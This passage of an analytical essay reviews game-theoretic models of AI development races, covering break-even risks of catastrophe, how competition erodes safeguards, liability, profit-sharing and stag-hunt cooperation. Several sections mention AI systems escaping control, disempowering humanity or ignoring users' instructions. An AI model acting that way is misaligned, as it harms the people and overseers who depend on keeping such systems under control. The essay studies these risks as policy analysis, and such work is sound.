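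According to the paper, this does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could drive development underground or never end. People in the industry read the paper within days. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the case for going ahead despite the risk of killing the whole species in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

Bostrom's averages don't describe a typical founder. By his reasoning, people who are old, ill or poor should favour an early launch, while comfortable, healthy people should prefer to wait. A rich, healthy 40-year-old has more to lose than most people and more time in which the risk could fall.

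### Objections to Bostrom's figures

Much of the published criticism concerns what society should do. Haggstrom objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and does not address consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. habryka, a commenter on LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, which would probably have ended in extinction long ago. Bostrom replied that it is still useful to work out the implications of a view that counts only existing people, though he does not endorse it as a complete moral position.

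A footnote in the paper illustrates why these critics are uneasy. According to the footnote, the risk can stand for the expected fraction of the population who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. The calculation would then justify killing 96% of people for certain if the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Many people would find this monstrous, but a founder who cared only about their own odds would see no difference between this and a 96% chance that everyone dies. Moral objections like these, however strong, don't change a selfish founder's break-even risk.

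Other objections do affect it, because they concern what people want for themselves. Jan Kulveit commented that most people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or for the world not to end. For a founder with such wishes, L includes their children's deaths as well as their own. Bostrom accepts that people have these wishes, but thinks concern for the young, which favours waiting, is roughly balanced by concern for elderly parents, who have less time. That reply addresses when to launch, but it does less to answer a parent who thinks a child's death in a catastrophe would be worse than their own.

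Another commenter warned that AI could make things worse than death, for example by leaving large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. A founder who fears this should use a larger L. But with a prize of 1,360 years, the break-even risk would fall to 50% only if L were 34 times the loss of 40 years of life.

Others in the discussion asked why the longer life has to come from superintelligence. One suggested cryonics, which means preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in research on ageing, would make it reasonable to wait longer. A longer life without AI can greatly lower the break-even risk, because it shrinks the prize and gives the founder more to lose. If ordinary medicine would give people 700 more years anyway, W and L would both be 700 years and the break-even risk would fall from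 97% to 50%. No such treatment exists, so this lowers the break-even risk only for a founder who has good reason to expect one in time.

### Doubts about domination

People may overrate power more than any other part of the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. The paper is mainly about states such as the United States and China, but several of its arguments also apply to companies.

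They doubt that any single advance would be enough to overpower rivals. If AI improves gradually, a system at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and robotics may progress too slowly for the leader to mass-produce them before others catch up.

A long lead would also be hard to keep. Catching up can be cheaper than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. A state could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, on which only level five stops the best-resourced states. A government that believed a rival was about to dominate the world might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

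They also argue that the danger doesn't end if the first AGI is under control. Later systems could still escape control, other people could misuse them, or a fearful state could start a preventive war, so a winner who wanted to stay alive could not use the new power however they liked.

These arguments make domination less likely but don't rule it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the size of possible leads as an open question, because AI that speeds up AI research could let the leader pull further ahead. The arguments also don't apply to the rest of the prize. A company can make its founder extremely rich without dominating anyone, and a cure for ageing would work just as well in a world with several powerful AI developers.

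Suppose, then, that power made up half of the prize and the founder stops expecting to get it, so W halves. Since the odds of catastrophe that a founder can accept, q / (1 − q), equal W / L, halving W halves those odds. The effect on the break-even risk depends on where it started:

| Size of the full prize | Break-even risk with the full prize | Break-even risk with half the prize |
|---|---|---|
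| 1/99 of L | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1/9 of L | 10% | 5.3% |
| Equal to L | 50% | 33% |
| 34 times L (Bostrom's basic case) | 97% | 94% |

A founder who thinks death is nine times as bad as winning is good, and who puts the risk of death at 7%, should go ahead for the full prize but stop if it is halved. Halving the prize would hardly change the mind of a founder who expects it to be another 1,400 years of life. Doubts about domination are therefore most likely to stop someone who wants power and already puts the risk close to the highest they would accept.

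A founder with no rivals can get a longer life only by building the system, but a founder who came second could take medicines that a rival's AI had discovered. W would then no longer include most of those extra years, because the founder could get them without winning. Founders would compete mainly for wealth, power and fame.

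## How competition raises the risk even when the prize is small

A developer can make its system safer by taking longer, but if it has rivals, one of them may win in the meantime. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) calculates how much extra risk competition can lead developers to take, even if they care far less about winning than about staying alive.

Polborn's opening example is the atomic bomb. In 1942, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, learned that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. Yet he was eventually willing to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million. Polborn thinks most people, like Compton, would accept some risk of ending the world for a good enough chance of winning.

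### A contest in which the loosest safeguards count

In the model, N developers each choose once, all at the same time, how loosely to restrict their own version of a new technology. For AI, looseness could mean how much a system is allowed to do on its own.

Everyone dies if any developer reaches a certain level of looseness, but nobody knows what that level is. The risk therefore depends only on how loose the loosest developer chooses to be.

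Looser safeguards also make the technology stronger. If there is no catastrophe, a developer's chance of winning is x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all the developers, where x is the looseness of a developer's safeguards and α measures how decisive an advantage is. Against a single rival, a developer with 10% stronger technology wins 57% of the time if α is 3, and 95% of the time if α is 30.

Winning is worth W, surviving without winning is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone. L is therefore 1, and a developer's average payoff is:

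(1 − risk) × chance of winning × W − risk

A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival can loosen its safeguards to match without adding any risk, because the rival's choice already determines the risk. Doing so also improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium, where no developer would want to change its choice on its own, all of them therefore match the least careful developer, even those that barely care about winning.

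Once everyone is at the same level, anyone who goes further adds risk. The developer keenest to win, the one with the largest W, has the most to gain from going further. If that developer prefers to stop, so do the others, so the outcome depends only on the largest W. A race between developers with Ws of 0.1 and 0.001 is as dangerous as a race between two developers with Ws of 0.1.

The worst equilibrium, in which every developer drops every safeguard, always exists. If a rival has already dropped all of its safeguards, a developer that keeps its own makes no one safer and reduces its chance of winning. Less dangerous equilibria may also exist. Polborn expects developers to settle on the least dangerous one if they can, and notes that they would do so if they moved in turn instead of all at once.

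### Two developers and five

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness. The risk in the least dangerous equilibrium is then:

risk = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + W/N) / (α × W)]

If dropping every safeguard would carry less risk than this, the developers simply drop them all. Otherwise, for a W of 0.1, which makes death ten times as bad as winning is good, calculating the risk from his formula gives:

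| | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 6.7% | 42% |
| Five developers | 4.5% | 32% |

The break-even formula implies that a developer with this W would accept a risk of at most 9%, even if it were certain to win. Yet when α is 30, two such developers end up at a 42% risk, although each has only an even chance of winning.

The developers choose only once, but it helps to imagine them loosening their safeguards in small steps. Suppose α is 30 and both start at a 1% risk. One developer loosens its safeguards by 1%. The risk rises from 1% to 1.01%, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.0001, while its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57%, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.007. The rival does the same, which returns both to an even chance of winning at a slightly higher risk. As the risk grows, each further 1% step adds more to it. At 42%, another step would add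 0.42 percentage points, and the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk.

Both developers would be better off with safeguards tight enough to remove the risk. Each would then have an average payoff of 0.05, compared with −0.39 at a 42% risk. Even at a 6.7% risk, each averages −0.02, which is worse than the 0 it would get by losing for certain to a rival that kept everyone safe.

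A lone developer would not take this risk. It wins no matter how strict its safeguards are, so making them any looser than complete safety requires would only endanger its life. In the previous section, the founder could win only by accepting some risk. Here a completely safe version of the technology exists, and developers abandon it only because they are competing.

Five developers are safer than two because each gets a smaller reward for the same danger. When α is 30, a 1% step raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 57% against one rival, but only from 20% to 25% against four. The danger to its own life doesn't shrink in the same way because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". Having more rivals also makes a developer less likely to win if it survives, so it has slightly less to lose, which encourages risk. Polborn shows that the smaller reward has the stronger effect as long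 as W is no larger than L.

The formula overstates the difference between two developers and five, because it only rules out gains from loosening safeguards slightly. With five developers, an α of 30 and a 32% risk, one developer could loosen its safeguards by 8%. The risk would rise to just under 35%, but that developer's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 72%, so it would gain from the change. If no developer can gain from a larger change either, the risk with five developers rises to about 38% when α is 30, and to about 4.7% when α is 3. The figures for two developers don't change, so the risk is still higher with two than with five, but by less than the table shows.

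### How small a prize is enough

For two developers and a small prize, the risk is roughly W × α/4, where W is the risk that either would accept for certain victory. When α is 30, competition therefore leads them to take about seven and a half times that risk. If both had Compton's limit of three in a million, they would take a risk of about 22 in a million, which is well over the limit but still tiny.

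A small prize leads to a large risk only if a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest. Polborn proves that for any prize above zero, there is a value of α high enough to make dropping every safeguard the only equilibrium. But that value can be enormous, and the model does not give a value of α for AI. α may be fairly low if followers can catch up cheaply, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue.

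The fear of death does restrain these developers somewhat, since a larger L lowers the risk they settle on. It has no such effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models when developers deploy AI. In that model, the catastrophe affects every developer's payoff equally, so it cancels out.

### When only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already shown that teams may cut safety even though a disaster leaves all of them with nothing. In its model, n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success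 and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The prize W is therefore e, and a team's own loss L is 1 − e, so more enmity makes winning more valuable and a disaster less of a loss, compared with a rival's success.

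If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of µ / (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. This gives the following risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Range of capability (µ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 95% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |

The bottom two rows are not very surprising, since teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The top row is a stronger result because two teams run a 50% risk of disaster even though they think a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

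The top two rows differ because of how much capability can vary between teams. When µ is 1, the largest possible gap in capability equals the advantage from dropping every precaution. Cutting safety a little then rarely changes who wins, so it isn't worth the danger. When µ is 0.1, the teams are so evenly matched that small cuts often decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, though researchers could favour approaches in which reducing safety gains little. They see more hope in reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

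### How information can add to the danger

Their most surprising result is that teams take more risk when they know more about who is ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is:

- 0% if neither team knows anyone's capability;
- 33% if each team knows only its own;
- 42% if each team knows both.

Cutting safety raises the risk of disaster only if the team that does it wins, because only the winner's AI can fail. A team that knows nothing about its capability expects to win half the time, so it has a good reason to be careful. But if a team knows it is weak, it expects to win rarely, so it can cut safety without adding much to the risk it expects. If the other team is weak too, one of them wins with poor safeguards.

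When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on the size of the lead. A team that is far ahead can be safe without losing its lead, because the other team would have to take an absurd risk to overtake it. If the teams are almost level, the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety nearly to nothing. When there is less enmity between the teams, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but in this model it is never safer than ignorance.

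### Why the models disagree about rivals

In the table for teams that know nothing, adding teams either raises the probability of disaster or leaves it at zero. Polborn's result is the opposite. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whose failed safeguards can kill everyone.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's poor safeguards do harm only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so its own carelessness is less likely to kill it than with two. But when nobody knows who is ahead, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much against four rivals as against one. Adding teams therefore strengthens the incentive to cut safety. In Polborn's model, the developer with the loosest safeguards endangers everyone even if it loses, so the main danger from loosening them stays the same as rivals join, while the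 benefit falls.

When teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams can make disaster less likely if capability varies widely enough, because a weak team is less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range (µ) of 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Polborn's result also depends on every developer facing the same unknown threshold. If one developer's safeguards are tight enough, the same safeguards are tight enough for all, so five developers using them are no more dangerous than one. This assumption might be right if the danger comes from a general fact about AI that nobody yet understands, but it would be wrong if each system could fail in its own way. Five systems that each had an independent 5% chance of killing everyone would together carry a risk of about 23%.

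A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Firms may race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm outside the market would suffer a catastrophe too, so it may as well take part and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

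Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up the risk from every AI lab instead of counting only the least careful lab or the winner. In the model, labs choose how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

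These figures assume that if all labs go at the same speed, the total danger doesn't depend on how many there are. Each lab then contributes a smaller share of the danger as others join, and reduces it less by slowing down alone. Gan also considers the case where each new lab adds its own full share of danger. The pressure on each lab to race then peaks at three labs and falls beyond that, which is closer to Polborn's result. But the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five that Gan considers, because each lab is another possible source of catastrophe.

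The same model also separates the effect of the contest from the effect of the externality among the labs. With three labs, removing each in turn gives:

| | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts the danger it creates for all three | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 12% |
| All labs follow the pace that is best for them jointly | 6% |

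The two forces make each other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will take more risk for any prize, and a contest gives it a prize to take risks for. The size of the effect is less certain, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore show what a contest could do, but not how much of the real labs' speed it explains.

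### If the assumptions change

Polborn assumes that a developer can loosen or tighten its safeguards without spending anything. He also considers a version in which developers spend money to make the technology stronger. This expense gives them all a reason to hold back, and if it rises steeply enough, even a very decisive contest no longer makes them completely reckless. Developers that care much less about winning may also stay behind the one that cares most instead of copying it.

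Firms are more tempted to cut safety work if it uses up staff and computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can make it either safer or more dangerous, so giving firms fewer resources isn't always the remedy. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend more on safety as well as on speed.

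Another assumption is that the prize stays the same size. If two of Polborn's developers loosen their safeguards equally, each still has an even chance of winning the same W, so the added risk gains them nothing. But faster progress might make the prize larger. Suppose W is 0.1 with complete safety and 0.3 at a 5% risk. If both developers take the risk, each one's average payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.09, so neither would want an agreement to stop.

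Safety also doesn't always slow a developer down. A company can't easily sell a system that ignores its users' instructions, so it has a commercial reason to fix that problem even in a race. The models describe the choice that remains after developers have done all the safety work that is profitable. Racing also offsets part of the gain from better safety research. In Gan's model, making that research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But they speed up because going fast has become less dangerous, so the risk falls only to 66%, which is three-quarters of the possible reduction.

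### When rivals can respond

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that developers choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay level with safety or behind it, but if either gets ahead, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Keeping level with safety is called pacing.

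Suppose that a firm's profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster if it races than if it paces, and 15 points a year slower if its rival races. If both race, their profits then grow only 5 points a year faster than if both pace. If getting ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster each year, the results for firms that start level with safety are roughly as follows:

- Below 5% a year, mutual pacing can't last, because even a race that both join is worth the danger.
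- Between 5% and 20%, the firms are in a kind of stag hunt. They may either pace or race, and pacing is better for both.
- Above 20%, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't, because a firm would rather slow down for a while and let its rival catch up.

These firms care only about their profits, yet a high enough risk stops them from racing. This supports the shared-cost argument at high levels of risk, but only if the firms can respond to each other before it is too late. If their technology is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up may cost too much, and the leader keeps racing.

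Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more difficulty pacing when they can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Regular inspection by outside evaluators could help the rival react sooner. Information has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams can't respond to a rival's choice and use knowledge of who is ahead only to decide when to gamble.

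*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that people respond to their rivals. Participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved them forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

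Participants made unsafe choices at least as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move, since participants were more likely to play unsafe after the opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if one player's choice could ruin both.

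## If rivals will build anyway: the risk that one developer adds

A developer that stays out of a race can still die in it, because a rival may build the dangerous system instead. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is q if the developer races. If it refrains, a rival builds with probability r, and the rival's system would kill everyone with probability q′. The added risk is then:

added risk = q − r × q′

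Suppose a developer's system and its rival's would each carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. Without a rival, the developer adds all 20 percentage points by building. If the rival has an even chance of building in its place, the developer adds 10 points. If the rival is 90% likely to build, the developer adds 2 points, and if the rival is certain to build, it adds nothing. The added risk can also be negative. If the rival is certain to build a system with a 30% risk, a developer whose system carries a 20% risk reduces the risk by 10 points by building first.

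Suppose also that a developer that races is sure to finish first, and that the loser gets nothing. A selfish developer should then race when:

(1 − q) × W − cost of building > added risk × L

With no rivals and no cost, this gives the same break-even risk as before. Rivals make the right-hand side smaller, so a developer that would not take the gamble alone may take it if it expects another developer to.

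The risk a developer adds is the right measure for a purely selfish decision, but a poor measure of its responsibility. If two people each throw a lit match into a barn full of hay, either can truthfully say that the barn would have burned down anyway. Similarly, if two developers are both certain to build, and the risk is 20% whether one or both of them do, neither adds any risk, even though the whole 20% would disappear if both stopped.

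### Small shares of a large risk

One person's share of a risk can also be small because many people contribute to it. AI Impacts describes someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. This person believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives, and that people who hand resources to such systems are gradually disempowering humanity. They care about that, but one client makes little difference to it, so they won't pay thousands of dollars more for the human lawyer.

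Suppose ten million clients of AI lawyers together raised everyone's risk of death by 50 percentage points. Each client would add one chance in 20 million on average. For a client who values their life at $10 million, that added risk costs 50 cents, while hiring the AI lawyer saves $9,900. Each client is therefore better off, from a selfish point of view, hiring the AI, even though hardly anyone would accept the combined 50% risk of death to save $9,900.

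In the AI Impacts example, a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet would count a 1% risk as a loss of less than a tenth of their career. If they also think someone else is 90% likely to deploy a similar model, their own deployment adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, which they would count as a loss of less than a hundredth of their career.

They also believe that models will become dangerous at some scale, so if this one turns out to be harmless, they will face the same choice again with a larger one. Fifty such decisions, each with a 1% risk, carry a combined risk of about 40%. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the risk of a setback also built up over repeated choices. In any single round, an unsafe choice earned more than a safe one whatever the opponent did, and two unsafe players even earned more than two safe ones. But over the whole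 race, two players did better by always playing safe if the maximum risk was above about 13%.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan studies the case in which the rival is certain to build. Two countries compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, called the leader, pays the cost of deployment and wins the prize if the system is safe. The follower pays nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the catastrophe.

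Take a 20% risk, an own loss of 100, a cost of 10, and a follower that gets no share of the prize. The average payoffs are:

- leader: 0.8 × W − 20 − 10
- follower: −20

The 20 is the expected loss from the catastrophe. Because it appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better when 0.8 × W exceeds the cost of 10, which means a prize above 12.5. But the prize must be above 37.5 for the leader to be better off than if nobody deployed, because it then has to cover the expected loss as well as the cost.

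Tan calls the range between these two prizes the "suicide region". At a prize of 30, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, countries would still start deploying at a prize of 12.5, but the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile would rise to 62.5. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore deters nobody and only widens the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss. A more probable catastrophe does deter deployment somewhat. At a 50% risk, countries would start deploying at a prize of 20 instead of 12.5, because the leader would be less likely to survive to enjoy the prize.

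The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which makes the same argument for general readers, places the United States and China in this region already. It describes two governments that understand the technology is unsafe but are each more afraid of the other getting it first.

Countries may deploy for even smaller prizes if each thinks it is the more careful one. Tan adds a "saviour premium", which is a country's own loss multiplied by the difference between its rival's risk and its own. With the figures above, a country that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 25% gains a premium of 5 by leading, so it deploys at a prize of 6.25. If it puts its rival's risk at 30%, the premium is 10, which is enough for it to deploy with no prize at all.

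The worse the catastrophe would be, the larger the premium, so a greater danger now speeds up the race. The developers who most fear AI and least trust their rivals have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals may each race because they believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. The premium also applies in full only if the rival is certain to build. If a developer has a 20% risk of causing the catastrophe and its rival has a 30% risk, the developer lowers the total risk by building only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to build otherwise.

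### Liability and a share for the loser

To measure how bad the outcome is, Tan imagines a planner who adds up both countries' payoffs. The planner counts the catastrophe once for each country and deploys only if the prize is above 62.5. So even a country that waited for a prize of 37.5 would deploy too early to maximize the two countries' combined payoff. The planner ignores deaths elsewhere, and counting them would raise the threshold.

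One of Tan's remedies is a liability that only the leader owes. It doesn't cancel out when a country compares leading with following, because a follower never pays it. To raise the prize at which deployment starts from 12.5 to 62.5, the liability must be twice a country's own loss, or 200 in the example. A liability of that size protects the two countries' joint interest, but it doesn't stop a leader from acting at an expected loss to itself. At a prize of 70, a leader that owed 200 after a catastrophe would expect −14, which is still better than the follower's −20.

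Nobody could collect this liability after extinction, so Tan wants developers to hand over the money in advance. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. In the example, a guaranteed loss of 40 would deter a leader as much as a 20% chance of owing 200. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of extinction. A smaller sum would still help, since each 10 of liability raises the starting prize by 2.5, but a leader that expected total dominance might give up the money and deploy anyway.

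His second remedy is to give the loser part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment to share the profits from AI after the race. If the loser gets 40%, the start of deployment again rises to 62.5. If the loser gets half, neither developer wants to lead, however large the prize, because the leader pays the cost and receives no more than the follower. Both might then wait for the other even when deployment would be good for them jointly. Tan accepts this because a delay, unlike extinction, can be made up later.

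No one could collect a fine after extinction, but a promise to share the prize would come due only if everyone had survived. Sharing still depends on the winner's willingness to keep that promise. A company's profits are fairly easy to share under a contract, but a country that had gained power over everyone else could break its word, and the loser could do little about it.

Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A country that sees its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unfinished system first. Tan is also sceptical that a "warning shot", meaning a serious AI disaster that most people survive, would slow the race. It might convince both countries that the catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model. A disaster could still slow the race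 by convincing each country that the other was now likely to stop, but the model excludes this because it assumes the rival never stops.

### A rival that might hold back

Tan states this assumption explicitly. He models a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This corresponds to r = 1 in the formula for added risk.

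Tan's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the AI rival will go ahead regardless, as his comparison with nuclear weapons shows. In his nuclear standoff, the rival won't strike if the other country doesn't. A country that refrains from striking therefore survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the figures above, a first strike would require a prize of 37.5 instead of 12.5.

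A real rival may be somewhere in between. If the developer that races is sure to lead, the prize at which racing becomes the better choice depends on r as follows:

| Chance that the rival builds if the developer refrains | Prize needed for racing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 0% | 37.5 |

At a prize of 30, racing gives an expected payoff of −6 and refraining gives −20 × r, so racing is better only if r, the probability that the rival builds, is above 30%. The size of the developer's own loss in a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only when the developer is certain that its rival will build. Otherwise, a larger loss raises the probability needed for racing to be better. If the loss is 200, the rival must be more than 65% likely to build, and if it is 1,000, more than 93%.

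Even if the rival is certain to build, racing can still add risk if the rival would take more care with nobody competing against it. Suppose the rival's risk falls from 20% to 15% when the developer stays out. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of risk, and the prize the developer needs rises from 12.5 to 18.75.

Tan's result also requires that the first system deployed determines whether everyone dies. Suppose instead that each system has an independent 20% chance of killing everyone, and that the leader can't stop its rival from deploying as well. Two systems then carry a 36% risk, so the developer adds 16 percentage points even though its rival is certain to build. It would need a prize of about 41 to justify racing, more than it would need with no rival.

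The outcome depends on the same distinction in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which considers whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Suppose a developer that does this gains 1 and inflicts a loss of h on itself and the same loss on its rival. If the losses from two developers add up and h is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gains 1/4 by going forward, whatever the other does, but if both go forward, each ends up at −1/2. If h is 3/2, going forward is a mistake even for a selfish developer, whatever its rival does. But if the second developer adds no further loss, the game with an h of 3/2 is a stag hunt, and a developer that expects its rival to go forward should do the same.

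*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* suggests that the right model is probably between these extremes. The argument that rivals will build it anyway therefore justifies racing only to the extent that the two systems' risks overlap. It doesn't justify any separate dangers that the second system brings.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In the two-by-two game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with a W of 1 and an L of 9, the developers faced a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% risk and a stag hunt at 20%. A developer that isn't sure what its rival will do should race if:

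(1 − q) × W > (1 − r) × q × L

This is the earlier rule, assuming that building costs nothing and both systems carry the same risk. When q is 5%, it holds however likely the rival is to build. When q is 20%, it holds only if the rival is more than 56% likely to build, and when q is 50%, only if that likelihood is above 89%.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that AI allows no stable deterrence unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can strike back if attacked. But Ash thought that building a superintelligence and using it were the same act, so a country that lost the race would have no chance to retaliate. Ikaxas answers that restraint becomes stable at the break-even risk, which can be far below 50%.

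But the worse it would be to lose to the rival, the more trust the developers need to cooperate. The game above assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, a developer facing a 20% risk should race when the rival is more than 29% likely to build, instead of 56%. Ash's worry can't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can leave both sides too nervous to cooperate.

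### When one side builds AGI regardless

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, whatever either does. Each can develop at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. The country that builds AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose a shared amount, c, because of the extra danger.

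A country does best to keep to the normal pace against a careful rival if:

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The right-hand side is the extra chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country has a 20% chance against an accelerating one. The right-hand side is then 2.4. If c is less than 2.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both countries can hold back as long as each expects the other to.

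Against a rival that accelerates, however, a country in this model should always accelerate too, no matter how large c is. As in Tan's model, the shared loss cancels because one reckless country is enough to impose all of it on both. They suffer it even if the careful country builds AGI first. That may be right if the danger is a war set off by the race, but it is hard to see why a careful country's system would escape control because its rival was hurrying. If the countries suffered c only when the accelerating one won, a careful country would prevent the loss 20% of the time, and once c was above 12, it would do best to stay careful whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues also note that the game changes if two accelerating countries create more danger than one.

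They also examine a longer race in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. If one country accelerates, the other sees this and accelerates from the next round onwards. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a country that breaks the agreement gets a head start of only one round, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round. If accelerating brings no extra income before AGI arrives, a shared cost of 0.24 is enough to sustain restraint, a tenth of what is needed when each country chooses only once. More profitable products along the way would make accelerating more tempting. As in the model of Fudenberg and Koh, the threat of a future race works only if the other side can detect the acceleration and respond in time.

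### When a careful state can still win

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing to build superintelligence, and give a careful state more influence over the danger. Each state can race or pause. If a state races and wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. A state that pauses takes full precautions and slows down, but it may still build superintelligence first, and do so safely.

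In the version of the model where the winner takes everything and small advantages matter a lot, a state that races against an equally capable state that has paused wins 82% of the time. Two equally capable states can then both keep pausing if the catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races.

This result differs sharply from that of the August 2026 game, in which a developer facing the same 15% risk, and a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, should race if it expects its rival to. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody dies. The total risk is about 12% if one state pauses and 15% if both race, so a state that joins the race adds nearly three percentage points of risk even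 when its rival is certain to race.

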